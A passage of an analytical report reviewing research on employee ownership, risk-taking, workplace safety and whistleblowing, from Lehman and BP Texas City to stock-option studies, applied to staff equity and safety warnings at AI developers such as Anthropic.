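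In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009) studied chief executives at a wider group of banks and reached a different conclusion. These executives did not reduce their holdings before or during the crisis, and they lost enormous sums. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found no evidence that they had hedged against a fall in the share price. At Lehman, Richard Fuld still had shares and stock units that the bank valued at about $237 million before tax, at $17 a share. If chief executives had seen a disaster coming, they would probably have sold much more, so perhaps they sincerely misjudged the risks.

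Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found that banks whose chief executives' incentives were better aligned with shareholders' interests did no better in the crisis, and may have done worse. Banks that relied more on options or cash bonuses did no worse, which counts against the idea that one badly designed form of pay caused the losses.

Both sides can be right about the facts, because an executive who receives new shares every year can sell some regularly and still hold a fortune in stock at the end. They disagree about what those facts imply. The size of the final loss does not show whether the risk was in the executive's interest, because an executive may gain on average from risking a collapse even without knowing whether or when it will come.

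Suppose an executive owns $40 million of her bank's shares. A safe strategy would pay her $2 million a year. A risky one would pay $10 million a year, but with a 10% chance each year of a collapse that wipes out her shares and ends her pay. Over ten years, the safe strategy earns her $20 million. The risky one has a 65% chance of destroying the bank, so it will probably cost her all $40 million. But it still earns her about $33 million on average after subtracting the expected loss on her shares, even if she never sells a share.

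Bhagat and Bolton (2011) studied executives' pay and share trading at 14 of the largest US financial institutions and largely agreed with Bebchuk and colleagues that incentives mattered. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's finding about alignment is compatible with that view, because shareholders can gain from risks that would hurt a bank's lenders. A chief executive who serves shareholders' interests may therefore take those risks deliberately.

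Beliefs and incentives are also hard to separate, because people who earn millions from a strategy have a strong reason to believe in it. Lehman's confidence in 2008 had some basis, since similar stock grants in the bad markets of 1998 and 2001 had worked out well for staff. Beliefs and incentives probably both contributed to the loss, but the evidence does not show how much each did.

Either explanation weakens the case for relying on a large stake to make people careful. If incentives were to blame, the rewards for taking risks outweighed what executives could lose on their shares. If executives were mistaken about the risks, a larger stake would have helped only by making them look harder for dangers they had missed. Personal liability can likewise help with overlooked dangers only by making people look harder, but it also makes a known risk more expensive for the people who take it.

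Two failures cannot show that staff ownership generally makes banks riskier. Lepetit and colleagues found lower risk at European banks where executives or other employees owned larger stakes, and banks with much less staff ownership also needed rescuing in 2008.

### Staff without a say

The two cases provide even less evidence about ordinary staff. Senior managers decided how much to borrow and how many mortgage securities to hold. The assistant with $600 of Lehman stock a year could lose all of it but had almost no way to make the bank safer.

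Voting rights would not have helped employees much. Board papers from Bear Stearns (2007) describe a trust meant to let employees with stock units vote at shareholder meetings, but the board took up the plan only in September 2007, six months before the bank's sale. Even with a vote, employees could have done little more than help elect directors once a year.

Many staff also had little chance of seeing the danger. A trader might know the risks in one department and nothing about those in others. Wilhelm, Chen and colleagues argue in *Investment Bank Governance and Client Relationships* that growing complexity weakened the internal governance that aligned individual bankers' interests with the bank's. A partner in a small bank could more easily see what colleagues were doing, had the authority to object, and could lose their home if nobody objected.

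The failures of Bear Stearns and Lehman therefore do not show whether well-informed staff with real power would have restrained their managers. An engineer who tests models at an AI developer may understand the dangers much better than most Lehman employees understood the bank's mortgage holdings. But that engineer does not have a partner's personal liability, and may not have a partner's authority to stop a bad decision.

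## Injury records and surveys of safety culture

Unlike most of Lehman's staff, factory workers can often see a danger and do something about it, and an accident may injure them as well as reduce their savings. If Hansmann is right, the workplace is where employee ownership is most likely to improve safety.

The evidence that employee ownership improves safety is weak. Older studies of the wood industry found no improvement. Newer American data show somewhat fewer injuries at companies with ESOPs, but it isn't clear that ownership is the reason. Injury rates are also a poor guide to the risk of a disaster.

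### Injuries in the wood industry

Grunberg (1986), in *Safety, Productivity and the Social Relations in Production*, compared ten worker cooperatives with four conventional firms in the plywood industry of the Pacific Northwest. The cooperatives had worse safety records, which Grunberg attributed to their tendency to over-report accidents and the conventional firms' tendency to under-report them.

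Reporting habits alone can produce a large gap in recorded injury rates. Suppose a cooperative mill and a conventional mill each have ten injuries a year per 100 workers. If the cooperative records nine of them and the conventional mill records six, the cooperative will appear 50% more dangerous even though the risk is the same. A member who helps elect the board may have less to fear from reporting an injury than an employee whose manager wants a clean record. The higher injury counts at the plywood cooperatives are therefore weak evidence that members neglected their own safety.

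Asking workers is one way around this problem. In *The Relationship of Employee Ownership and Participation to Workplace Safety*, Grunberg, Moore and Greenberg (1996) drew on answers from 1,285 workers in the wood-products industry, at cooperatives, ESOP companies, and conventional firms with and without a union. On various indicators of safety, the cooperatives and ESOP companies either did no better than the conventional firms or did worse. Workers' accounts have flaws too, since people who often discuss safety may remember more accidents, but better record-keeping can't easily explain this result.

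Grunberg and colleagues point instead to the precarious finances of the employee-owned firms, and conclude that employee ownership of a vulnerable firm may endanger its workers. A mill that is short of cash may put off replacing a worn saw guard, whoever owns it. Workers who could lose both their jobs and their savings if the mill closed may be especially willing to accept the delay, taking more risk with their own safety to reduce the risk to the firm.

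In a reply titled *Employee Ownership, Participation and Workplace Safety*, Kardas (1997) warned researchers not to assume that workers who own a firm have much say in running it. This matters especially for ESOP companies, because a trustee usually votes most of the shares.

### Recent American data

The best recent evidence comes from the injury reports that American employers file with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Palis and Kruse (2024), in *Establishments Which Adopt ESOPs Generally Become Safer Over Time*, matched these reports to records of ESOPs for 2016 to 2019. They compared 40,889 establishments, such as shops and factories, belonging to 3,166 ESOP firms against 212,044 other establishments.

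They calculated each establishment's injury rate as

injuries and illnesses in the year × 200,000 ÷ hours worked by all employees

The injury rate is the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked, the total for 100 people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A factory with 12 injuries in 500,000 hours has a rate of 4.8, close to the average of 4.87 in the data. The rate is unstable at very small sites. With five full-time workers, a single injury produces a rate of 20, so Palis and Kruse left out establishments with fewer than eight employees.

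Palis and Kruse found that ESOP establishments had between 0.44 and 0.66 fewer injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers than those without ESOPs, after allowing for industry, size, hours, union status and whether the company was public or private. The difference is 9% to 13%, about as large as the estimated effect of having a union. They calculate that if every American firm had an ESOP, there would be between 315,000 and 455,000 fewer injuries and illnesses each year, but this assumes that the plans cause the whole difference.

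There are reasons to doubt that they do. Five large retailers (Target, Lowe's, Publix, Walmart and Costco) account for 44% of the ESOP establishments, so the result may partly reflect how those companies run their shops. Most of the five are listed companies, whose ESOPs usually hold very little of the stock. A shop assistant with a small holding has little reason to avoid a back injury for the sake of the share price, compared with the other reasons to avoid one.

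Palis and Kruse also looked at 374 companies that adopted an ESOP during the period, and found a statistically significant fall in injuries in the second year after adoption. This is better evidence of cause and effect because it compares the same companies before and after adoption. But only companies that adopted a plan in 2016 or 2017 could have reached their second year before the data ended, so the estimate rests on fewer than 374 companies. Many companies set up an ESOP when an owner retires, and new managers may change safety practices at the same time. Palis and Kruse describe their evidence as preliminary.

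The reporting problem also affects this study. Loushine and Wolff note in *Does OSHA’s Injury Tracking Application Data Provide Reliable Representation* that recent research has questioned the reliability of employers' injury records. The true difference in safety is larger than 9% to 13% if ESOP companies report more honestly, as Grunberg believed the cooperatives did, and smaller if co-owners press one another not to report injuries.

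### Ownership or a say in decisions

The evidence that participation in decisions makes workplaces safer is more consistent. *Workplace organizational correlates of lost-time accident rates in manufacturing* used questionnaires sent to managers and worker representatives at 718 workplaces, and obtained at least some information on 58% of them. Workplaces that involved workers more in general decisions had fewer accidents that led to lost working time. *Overview of the relationship between organizational and workplace factors and injury rates* reviewed studies that each compared at least 20 workplaces, and found that injury rates were consistently lower where workers were given more power and safety tasks were delegated.

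These comparisons can't show whether trust or safety came first, since managers may trust staff more when accidents are rare. *Human Resource Management Practices and Organizational Injury Rates* partly addresses this problem by comparing personnel practices at 49 British organisations with their injury rates one and two years later. Of the five practices studied, only empowerment (roughly, how much authority staff have over their work) predicted fewer injuries once the others were taken into account. But good management may explain both trust in staff and fewer accidents.

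*Employee Ownership, Employee Attitudes, and Firm Performance* (Kruse and Blasi, 1995) reviewed 25 studies of attitudes and behaviour and found that employee ownership does not automatically make workers feel more involved in decisions. It may, however, strengthen the effect of involvement where that already exists. An ESOP company might therefore become safer only if managers gave staff a real role in decisions when they introduced the plan. The injury data from ESOP companies don't separate the effect of ownership from that of involvement, although Palis and Kruse suggest greater involvement as one possible explanation for their results, alongside lower staff turnover and better-aligned incentives.

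### When a colleague slacks

Injury records show only what happened, but surveys can show whether employees with a stake in their company are more willing to act when they see something wrong. In theory, people who share in profits should watch one another more closely. Freeman, Kruse and Blasi (2010) tested this in *Worker Responses to Shirking under Shared Capitalism*, using a national survey and surveys of about 38,000 employees at 14 companies. "Shared capitalism" is their term for profit sharing, bonuses tied to a group's results, employee share ownership and stock options.

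Researchers asked employees at 14 companies what they would do if they saw a colleague "not working as hard or well as he or she should". 47% said they would be somewhat or very likely to talk to the colleague, and 52% said the same about telling a supervisor or manager. At some of the companies, the researchers also asked about past behaviour, and 59% of employees said they had seen a colleague work poorly for an extended period. Of these, 34% had talked to the colleague, 46% had told a supervisor or manager, and 29% had done nothing.

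Freeman and colleagues combined each person's answers into a score from 3 to 12, with higher scores meaning more willingness to step in. They also gave employees points for taking part in shared capitalism and for the size of their stake. People with more points were more willing to step in, but the difference was small. At the 14 companies, each point added about 0.03 to the score. Belonging to an employee involvement team, which gives staff a part in decisions, added 0.57. Five points, enough to put someone in the top group for shared capitalism, added about a quarter as much as being on a team.

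Bonuses also mattered more clearly than shares, and employees with larger profit-sharing bonuses were more willing to step in. Owning company stock made no clear difference once Freeman and colleagues used their fullest set of controls, although some forms of ownership did, as did receiving stock options in the previous year. The size of the shareholding didn't seem to matter. Freeman and colleagues suggest that ownership may work by changing how people see their relationship with the company, rather than through the money at stake.

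Freeman and colleagues surveyed employees at one company before and after it introduced a new profit-sharing plan. The share likely to talk to a slacking colleague rose from 42% to 55% in six months. The share likely to tell a supervisor or manager rose only from 64% to 68%, which could easily be chance. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't follow individuals, and the second survey drew many more replies. Still, few other answers changed, which makes it more likely that the plan was responsible.

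Confronting a slacker is very different from challenging a profitable decision. Of the employees who had acted against a slacker, 45% said other employees appreciated it, but co-owners may resent an engineer who asks to delay a launch. The engineer would also usually be challenging a manager rather than a peer, over a danger that is harder to see than an idle co-worker. Freeman and colleagues did not ask about challenges of this kind.

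The reasons people gave for staying silent would probably apply more strongly to such a challenge. The most common reason was that dealing with a slacker was the supervisor's job (45%), followed by the fear that the slacker would resent it (41%). Employees with more shared capitalism were more likely to fear resentment, perhaps because a colleague might think they cared only about the money. Shared capitalism also had less effect on people who planned to look for another job and on those in companies with high injury rates, where speaking up might do the most good.

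### The Texas City explosion

A company whose employees rarely get hurt may still be at risk of a disaster. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the liquid was 158 feet deep at 1:04 p.m., but the control system indicated about 8 feet. Liquid then burst from a stack that had no flare to burn it off safely. The explosions and fires at 1:20 p.m. killed 15 people, injured another 180 and caused more than $1.5 billion in losses.

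On the Board's recommendation, BP set up an outside panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many workers and people living nearby. Preventing them depends on measures such as sound design, maintenance, working alarms and training.

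BP had greatly improved personal safety, and it mistook the falling injury rate for a sign that process safety was acceptable too. The panel found that this gave the company false confidence. It did not try to determine the cause of the explosion, but it found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries, including Texas City. It also found that BP had not established trust and good communication between managers and workers at three of them.

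The regulator made a similar mistake. The Chemical Safety Board criticised OSHA for concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates, according to Convenience Store News' *BP, OSHA Get 'F' in Government's Final Report*. Texas City had several fatal accidents over 30 years, but OSHA completed only one planned process safety inspection there in that time, in 1998.

The two kinds of safety differ partly because of how often people get feedback. A factory with dozens of minor injuries a year can try a new type of glove and soon see whether it helps. A refinery may neglect its alarms for ten years without an explosion, and each year without one makes the neglect look more reasonable. The panel warned that people in this position "can forget to be afraid".

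None of the injury studies described here tested whether employee ownership prevents major accidents, and such a test would be difficult. Suppose 40,000 establishments each have a one in 10,000 chance of a major accident in a given year. They would average four a year in total. If employee ownership cut the risk by 13%, the top of Palis and Kruse's range, the average would fall to about 3.5. Researchers would need many years of data to distinguish that drop from chance.

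The most serious AI risks are more like a refinery explosion than a fall from a ladder. An AI developer can count the wrong answers its model gives or the harmful requests it fails to refuse, and reduce those numbers with each release. These improvements are real, but they don't show that the developer could prevent a rare failure that harms millions of people. An AI disaster could also mostly harm people outside the company, unlike workplace injuries, which mostly harm employees.

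The 9% to 13% lower injury rate at ESOP companies is therefore little reason to expect AI developers with employee shareholders to be safer for the public. The studies of participation are somewhat more relevant, because a company is more likely to catch a rare danger if the people who notice it have some authority over the work. At an AI developer, this could mean letting the engineers who run safety tests delay a release when they doubt the results, even if every routine measure is improving.

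## Whistleblowing: company records and experiments

An engineer with no authority to delay a release can still warn managers, a regulator or the press. Owning a stake in the company could raise or lower the chance that they do. Employee owners lose money if a fraud or hidden fault keeps growing, but they usually also lose money when it becomes public.

Most research on employee ownership and whistleblowing concerns false accounting. The best-known American study found fewer whistleblowers at companies that granted staff more stock options, though the options may not be the reason. Experiments suggest that whether staff report wrongdoing depends partly on when they can sell their shares. The evidence is stronger that rewards and protection from retaliation encourage people to report.

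### Options at companies accused of misreporting

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether companies use stock options to keep ordinary staff quiet. They began with class-action lawsuits in which shareholders accused American companies of misreporting their finances between 1996 and 2011. There were 784 cases at 663 companies, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016). They compared the accused companies with every company in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that had no alleged violation, so the two groups may have differed in many ways besides honesty.

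The table shows the average grants to staff below the top executives, which ProMarket reported from a talk by Call.

| Companies | Options granted, as a share of all the company's stock |
|---|---|
| Control group | 1.62% |
| Accused companies, before the alleged misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, during it | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after it | 1.67% |
| During misreporting, where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
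| During misreporting, where no employee did | 2.44% |

The last two figures must come from a slightly different sample, since both are below the overall average of 2.49%. Staff also held options from earlier grants. Posner, who summarised the study for the law firm Cooley, reports that employees held options on 3.47% of the stock at companies with a whistleblower and 6.14% at those without.

The proposed mechanism is that employees with stock options lose money by exposing fraud. Companies that misreport usually overstate their profits, which raises the share price and makes options more valuable. Suppose an employee has options to buy 10,000 shares at $20, and false accounts have helped push the price to $30. She could make $100,000 by using the options today. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found that shares fell by about 20% on average in the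 two days around a fraud's exposure. A fall of that size would take the price to $24 and her gain to $40,000, so speaking up would cost her $60,000.

Columbia Business School promoted the study with a statement from Rajgopal that "even a small increase in stock-based incentives" can make employees less likely to report wrongdoing. Call and colleagues were more cautious in the article, where they acknowledged that they could not observe why employees spoke up or stayed silent and described their evidence as circumstantial.

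### Weighing the objections

In a published discussion of the article, Sloan (2016) found the pattern intriguing but called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". Sloan suggested that managers' own incentives may play a part. Executives with many options have a motive to inflate profits, and a company that grants many options to its executives may also grant many to its other employees.

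The study's figures give some support to this view. The accused companies were already granting options over 2.17% of their stock before the alleged misreporting began, so nearly two-thirds of the gap between them and the control group already existed by then. Only the later rise to 2.49% could have been payment for silence.

Even that rise has another possible explanation. Nittai Bergman and Dirk Jenter found in 2007 that companies tend to pay staff in options when staff are too optimistic about the company's value. False profits are likely to make staff too optimistic. A company could therefore grant more options while its accounts are false, and fewer after the truth comes out, even if its managers never think about whistleblowers.

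The gap in option grants between companies with and without a whistleblower may partly reflect their industries. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare but only 14% elsewhere, and they attribute this to a law that rewards people who report fraud against the government. If healthcare companies also grant fewer options than, say, software companies, then companies with whistleblowers would have lower grants on average even if options had no effect on whether employees reported fraud. The comparison also rests on few cases. *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud* (Morris, 2017) reports that only about 10% of the accused companies had a whistleblower, which would be about 66 companies.

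Still, none of these alternatives easily explains everything that Call and colleagues found. Optimism among staff could explain the changes over time, but it does not obviously explain why there were fewer whistleblowers. Differences between industries could explain that, but not the changes over time. Large option holdings probably make some employees less willing to expose false accounts. The evidence that managers grant options for that purpose is much weaker.

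The study also misses fraud that stayed hidden, because every accused company in it was caught, or at least sued. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how much fraud usually stays hidden by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, which came under extra scrutiny after the accounting firm collapsed. They concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light, and that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

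The companies missing from the sample could bias the study in either direction. If options kept staff at some companies so quiet that nobody ever found the fraud, those companies aren't in the sample and the true effect is larger than it appears. But the sample also leaves out any company where employee owners noticed a false entry and had it corrected before shareholders could sue. The study therefore can't measure one of the main ways staff ownership might reduce misconduct.

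### Flattering the accounts legally

Staff can also mislead investors without breaking the law. One way is earnings management, which means presenting results or arranging business to give a misleading picture of performance. In *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), Kip Holderness, Adrienna Huffman and Melissa Lewis-Western report finding more of it at companies that increased stock options for ordinary staff.

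The increase came from changes to the business itself, such as selling on overly lenient credit or making more goods than the company could sell. Overproduction raises reported profit because it spreads fixed costs over more units. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $1 million and sells 100,000 units. If it makes only those units, each is assigned $10 of fixed cost. If it makes 200,000, each is assigned $5, and reported profit rises by $500,000 even though 100,000 units are unsold.

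Ordinary staff have more opportunity than executives to flatter the results, because they make the day-to-day decisions on credit and production. The relationship was stronger at companies with fewer employees, where free-riding is less of a problem and colleagues can watch one another more effectively. So the conditions that theorists expect to make employee ownership productive may also make it easier for staff to flatter the results. The relationship was weaker at companies with more independent boards. Holderness and colleagues add that the extra effort encouraged by options may outweigh the harm.

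The form of pay seems to matter for accountants too. *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality* (Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues, 2022) found that companies with relatively well-paid accounting staff tended to publish better financial reports, but that reports tended to be worse when that pay depended on results. Both relationships were stronger where senior executives had more to gain from misreporting. The study compares companies that chose their own pay, so it has the same weaknesses as the panel studies of risk.

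### Experiments on when staff can sell

In an experiment, researchers rather than companies decide what people own, which removes the problem of self-selection. Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, found that stock the holder can sell at any time led to less whistleblowing than restricted stock, which the holder can't sell until later. Rose and colleagues point out that a manager who is free to sell can do so before anybody speaks up and the price falls.

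An example shows why a restriction on selling might matter so much. Suppose an employee has $100,000 of shares and learns of a fraud. The shares will lose 20% of their value if the fraud comes out now, and 60% if it keeps growing and comes out in three years. If she can't sell for three years, she loses $20,000 by reporting the fraud, while she loses on average $60,000 times the chance that it comes out anyway if she stays silent. Leaving aside retaliation, she is better off reporting if that chance is above one in three, and Dyck and colleagues think about a third of frauds come to light. If she can sell today, she loses nothing by staying silent, although selling on secret information is illegal.

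*How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, reports an experiment with 211 people, mostly managers or executives, who had received stock options from an employer. Participants read about a department manager who discovers that a division manager is recording ordinary expenses as long-term assets, which overstates profits. Options made up about 80% of the department manager's yearly pay. Participants then rated how likely they would be to report the division manager through an anonymous hotline, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

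The researchers randomly varied whether the first options became usable the next day or in four years, and whether they gave the right to buy shares worth $30 for $20 or for $40. The average ratings were as follows.

| | Right to buy at $20 | Right to buy at $40 |
|---|---|---|
| First options usable the next day | 6.04 | 5.45 |
| First options usable in four years | 5.49 | 5.80 |

People whose options were valuable and about to become usable were the most willing to report fraud, the opposite of what one might expect if a gain within reach keeps people quiet. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that people with something immediate to lose see more clearly why the fraud has to stop. But the differences are small, and the researchers used one-sided tests. Under the usual two-sided tests, the pattern is statistically significant only after they adjust for participants' experience and self-interest.

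Scheetz and colleagues also surveyed a separate group of 216 salaried employees without such options. Their willingness to report averaged 5.85, compared with 5.69 for option holders, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers see this as support for Sloan, but the support is weak because they did not assign people to the two groups at random, and 57% of the second group had held options at some point. The figures are also compatible with option holders being almost half a point less willing to report.

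Their most worrying finding is that 65% of participants whose options were about to become usable said they would sell their stock on discovering the improprieties. When asked, 85% of participants said they realised that this was insider trading. Willingness to sell was unrelated to willingness to report, so some people apparently intended to do both. They would help expose the fraud, but at the expense of whoever bought their shares.

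All these ratings describe what people think they would do, and saying in a survey that you would report wrongdoing carries no risk. Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr (2016) ran a laboratory experiment in which reporting cost both the reporter and the wrongdoer real money. They paired 111 employees with 111 managers, and 88 of the managers misappropriated money meant for donations. Only 33 employees reported it, or 38% of those who could have. The contrast with average ratings near 6 out of 7 is a reason to distrust stated intentions, although the task was very different from the one Scheetz and colleagues set. People who scored highly on a personality test for honesty and humility were more likely to report.

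### Evidence that ownership helps

Some research suggests there is more openness where staff have a stake. Chinese companies with employee share plans had a lower risk of a share-price crash, and people who shared in profits were more willing to report on their peers or confront a slacking colleague. The finding by Rose and colleagues can also be read favourably, as implying that a company can give staff shares and still hear their concerns if it makes them hold the shares for long enough.

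The difference between internal and external reporting can reconcile much of this evidence with that of Call and colleagues. A warning to a manager may let the company fix the problem before it does much damage to the share price, while a report to a regulator or a newspaper will usually lower the price at once. Employee owners therefore have a financial reason to report problems internally rather than externally. Most of the favourable studies concern information that stays inside the company, whereas Call and colleagues counted reports that went outside.

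Dyck and colleagues tested the theory that investors and others with money at risk are the ones who expose fraud publicly, and the data did not support it. The result did not change when they added to this group employees at the quarter of companies with the largest option holdings per employee. The test was blunt because it combined these employees with shareholders, auditors and financial analysts.

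Managers can ignore a quiet warning. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that most employees who later sued under the False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government, said their company had ignored the problem, and that only 6% of cases led to an internal investigation. Employees who got a good response would rarely have needed to sue, so these figures are weak evidence of how companies usually respond. But they do show why an employee might eventually have to report a problem outside the company, which a large stake discourages.

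### Rewards

Ordinary employees expose a substantial share of corporate fraud, though they are seldom paid to look for it. Dyck and colleagues examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In about 30% of cases, the company's own governance exposed the fraud, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the rest, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10%, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, 7%, and shareholders 3%. Employees learn about fraud in the course of their work, while outside investors have to search for it.

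The False Claims Act lets a person who knows of fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues therefore looked at healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Three employees in their sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Baseless lawsuits were no more common in healthcare than elsewhere, so the possible reward doesn't seem to have led to many more false accusations.

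Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so Dey and colleagues ran a cleaner test using three American appeals court decisions that increased what whistleblowers could expect to gain under the Act. Each decision applied only in certain districts. In a difference-in-differences comparison covering more than 5,000 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012, the affected courts received 6.9% more cases. The government investigated these cases for longer, and a slightly higher share ended in a settlement. If the money had mostly attracted people with weak claims, that share should have fallen. Employees were also no less likely to raise the problem inside the company first.

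Rewards can discourage people who don't qualify for them. ASIS International's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018) describes an experiment by Leslie Berger, Stephen Perreault and James Wainberg with 166 graduate accounting students. A reward made reporting seem more likely, but setting a minimum size for qualifying frauds made reporting of smaller ones seem less likely. The SEC has such a minimum. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of penalties, but only when the penalties exceed $1 million. ProMarket reports that by early 2017 the SEC had received more than 14,000 tips and paid 34 people.

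Many people report wrongdoing with little prospect of money. According to ProMarket, Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young examined a survey of about 42,000 US federal employees and found that moral concerns mattered more than personal benefit in the decision to report. Rewards don't necessarily weaken such motives. In a laboratory experiment, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (*Motivating Whistleblowers*, 2018) found that payment made people significantly more likely to report and did little to reduce the effect of social approval.

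### Retaliation

Whistleblowers often face retaliation. Dyck and colleagues found that 82% of named employees reported losing their job, resigning under pressure or having to accept significantly different duties, but there were only 17 such employees. In Dey and colleagues' larger sample, more than a third of employees said that their company had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation.

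The long-run damage was smaller than those figures might suggest. Dey and colleagues compared up to 1,168 whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex and similar age and position. Judging by the neighbourhoods they lived in, the whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year, up to ten years later. The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of such losses. But the law behind these rewards is unusually generous, and most employees who report wrongdoing have no claim to anything similar.

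More employees come forward when retaliation would hurt them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less frightening. Employees then filed more complaints about workplace safety, and regulators found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the additional complaints had merit. The effect was concentrated at companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

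Some evidence suggests that protecting workers from retaliation prevents injuries. In most American states, an employer can generally dismiss a worker without giving a reason, but many states came to forbid dismissals for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024) found that these protections substantially reduced injuries. They estimate that the protections explain 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994.

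Grittner and Johnson (2021), in *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, found the same relationship in reverse. When counties joined an immigration enforcement programme called Secure Communities, workplaces with Hispanic workers had fewer safety complaints but more injuries. Grittner and Johnson argue that employers most likely spent less on safety once workers became afraid to complain.

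The research on retaliation has better evidence than any study of staff equity, because it uses changes in law that no single company chose, and some of it measures injuries as well as reports. It also suggests that equity could discourage warnings even if a warning had no effect on the share price, because an employee who forfeits unvested shares on dismissal has more to lose from retaliation than one paid only a salary.

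### From fraud to safety warnings

A warning about an AI model differs from a report of fraud in ways that affect how all this evidence applies. False accounts break a known law, and documents can usually prove it. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may be objecting to a legal release because of a harm that may never happen. There may be no stolen money to recover and share with the engineer, and whistleblower protection laws may not apply. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees often don't know about regulators' whistleblowing programmes or doubt that the regulator will act. Employees would have even more reason to doubt this if no rule had been broken.

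The research on workplace complaints is closer to the AI case in one respect, because it concerns danger rather than accounting. But a safety inspector can compare an unguarded saw with a written standard, while few outsiders could check an engineer's claim about what a model might do. Protecting the engineer from dismissal may therefore be necessary but not enough.

Public opinion may also do less to encourage warnings about unfamiliar risks. Butler and colleagues found that the prospect of public judgement made people more likely to report fraud when the public knew what harm it did, but less likely when the public did not. An engineer who warns of a catastrophe that most people have never considered may expect ridicule rather than gratitude.

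The sums are different too. Anthropic employees held an average of $47 million of shares when the company listed. A 1% fall in the share price would cost an employee with that holding about $470,000, more than three times the expected reward under the False Claims Act.

A financial stake can influence judgement more when the risks are uncertain. Suppose an engineer has $1 million of shares, and delaying a release would lower their value by 4%, or $40,000. An accident after the release might halve the share price. If the chance of an accident is 5%, the release would cost her $25,000 on average, so she would gain from staying quiet. If the chance is 10%, it would cost her $50,000, so she would gain from a warning that led to a delay. An accountant who finds a false entry usually knows it is false, but the engineer might honestly believe either estimate of the risk, and the lower one gives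 her a financial reason to say nothing.

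## What staff at AI developers own and what they control

An engineer's financial reason to keep quiet about a dangerous model depends on how much of the company she owns, when she can sell, and how much the share price depends on the release. Whether she can change anything by speaking up depends partly on who elects the board. Staff at the leading AI developers own much more than the typical employee shareholder in the older research, but at almost all of these companies others hold the votes that elect the board.

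### How much Anthropic's staff own

The best figures come from Anthropic's filings before it listed on November 19, 2026. Citing these filings, Cameron reports that employees held around 1.8 billion stock options, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other equity awards. At the offer price of $83, an average option was worth about $80 if exercised immediately, which values the options at about $144 billion in total. If each of the other awards is worth a full share, they add about $91 billion.

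The $235 billion total is slightly below the quarter of a trillion dollars that Cameron reports, probably because the counts are rounded. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, the same awards were worth about $277 billion.

These sums are only a rough guide to what current staff own. Filings of this kind normally count unvested options and omit shares that staff have already bought, and some awards may belong to former employees. The average for the 5,300 staff is about $44 million or $47 million each, depending on which total is used, but holdings vary widely. Hill.com, which Cameron cites, estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and about 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. By those estimates, nearly half the workforce holds less than $10 million, though almost everyone has at least $1 million on paper.

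The average option behaves almost exactly like a share because its purchase price is so low. If the share price fell by 10% from $83, the gain on the option would fall by 10.4%, and the option would become worthless only if the share lost more than 96% of its value. A holder is therefore like the early employee in the worked example, who had a large paper gain to protect, rather than the recruit, who had nothing to lose. The evidence that staff shares are associated with caution about the firm's own results probably applies better to these employees than the evidence that new options encourage boldness. An option granted today at today's price would be different because its holder would have no gain to protect.

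Press figures for the company's total value conflict. Cameron reports that it briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day of trading and ended the day at $1.27 trillion. If both figures used the same number of shares, the price must have risen from $111.50 at the open to more than $153 before closing at $97.17. More likely, the figures use different share counts and prices. The 15.3 billion issued shares would be worth $1.27 trillion at the offer price of $83. With the 2.9 billion staff awards included, the total is 18.2 billion shares, worth just over $2 trillion at the opening price. If this is right, the issued shares alone were worth about $1.49 trillion at the close.

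By the same calculation, staff awards amount to about 16% of the company, whereas an ESOP at a listed American company typically owns less than 2%. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, which comes to nearly $20 billion at the offer price.

### Selling and giving away the shares

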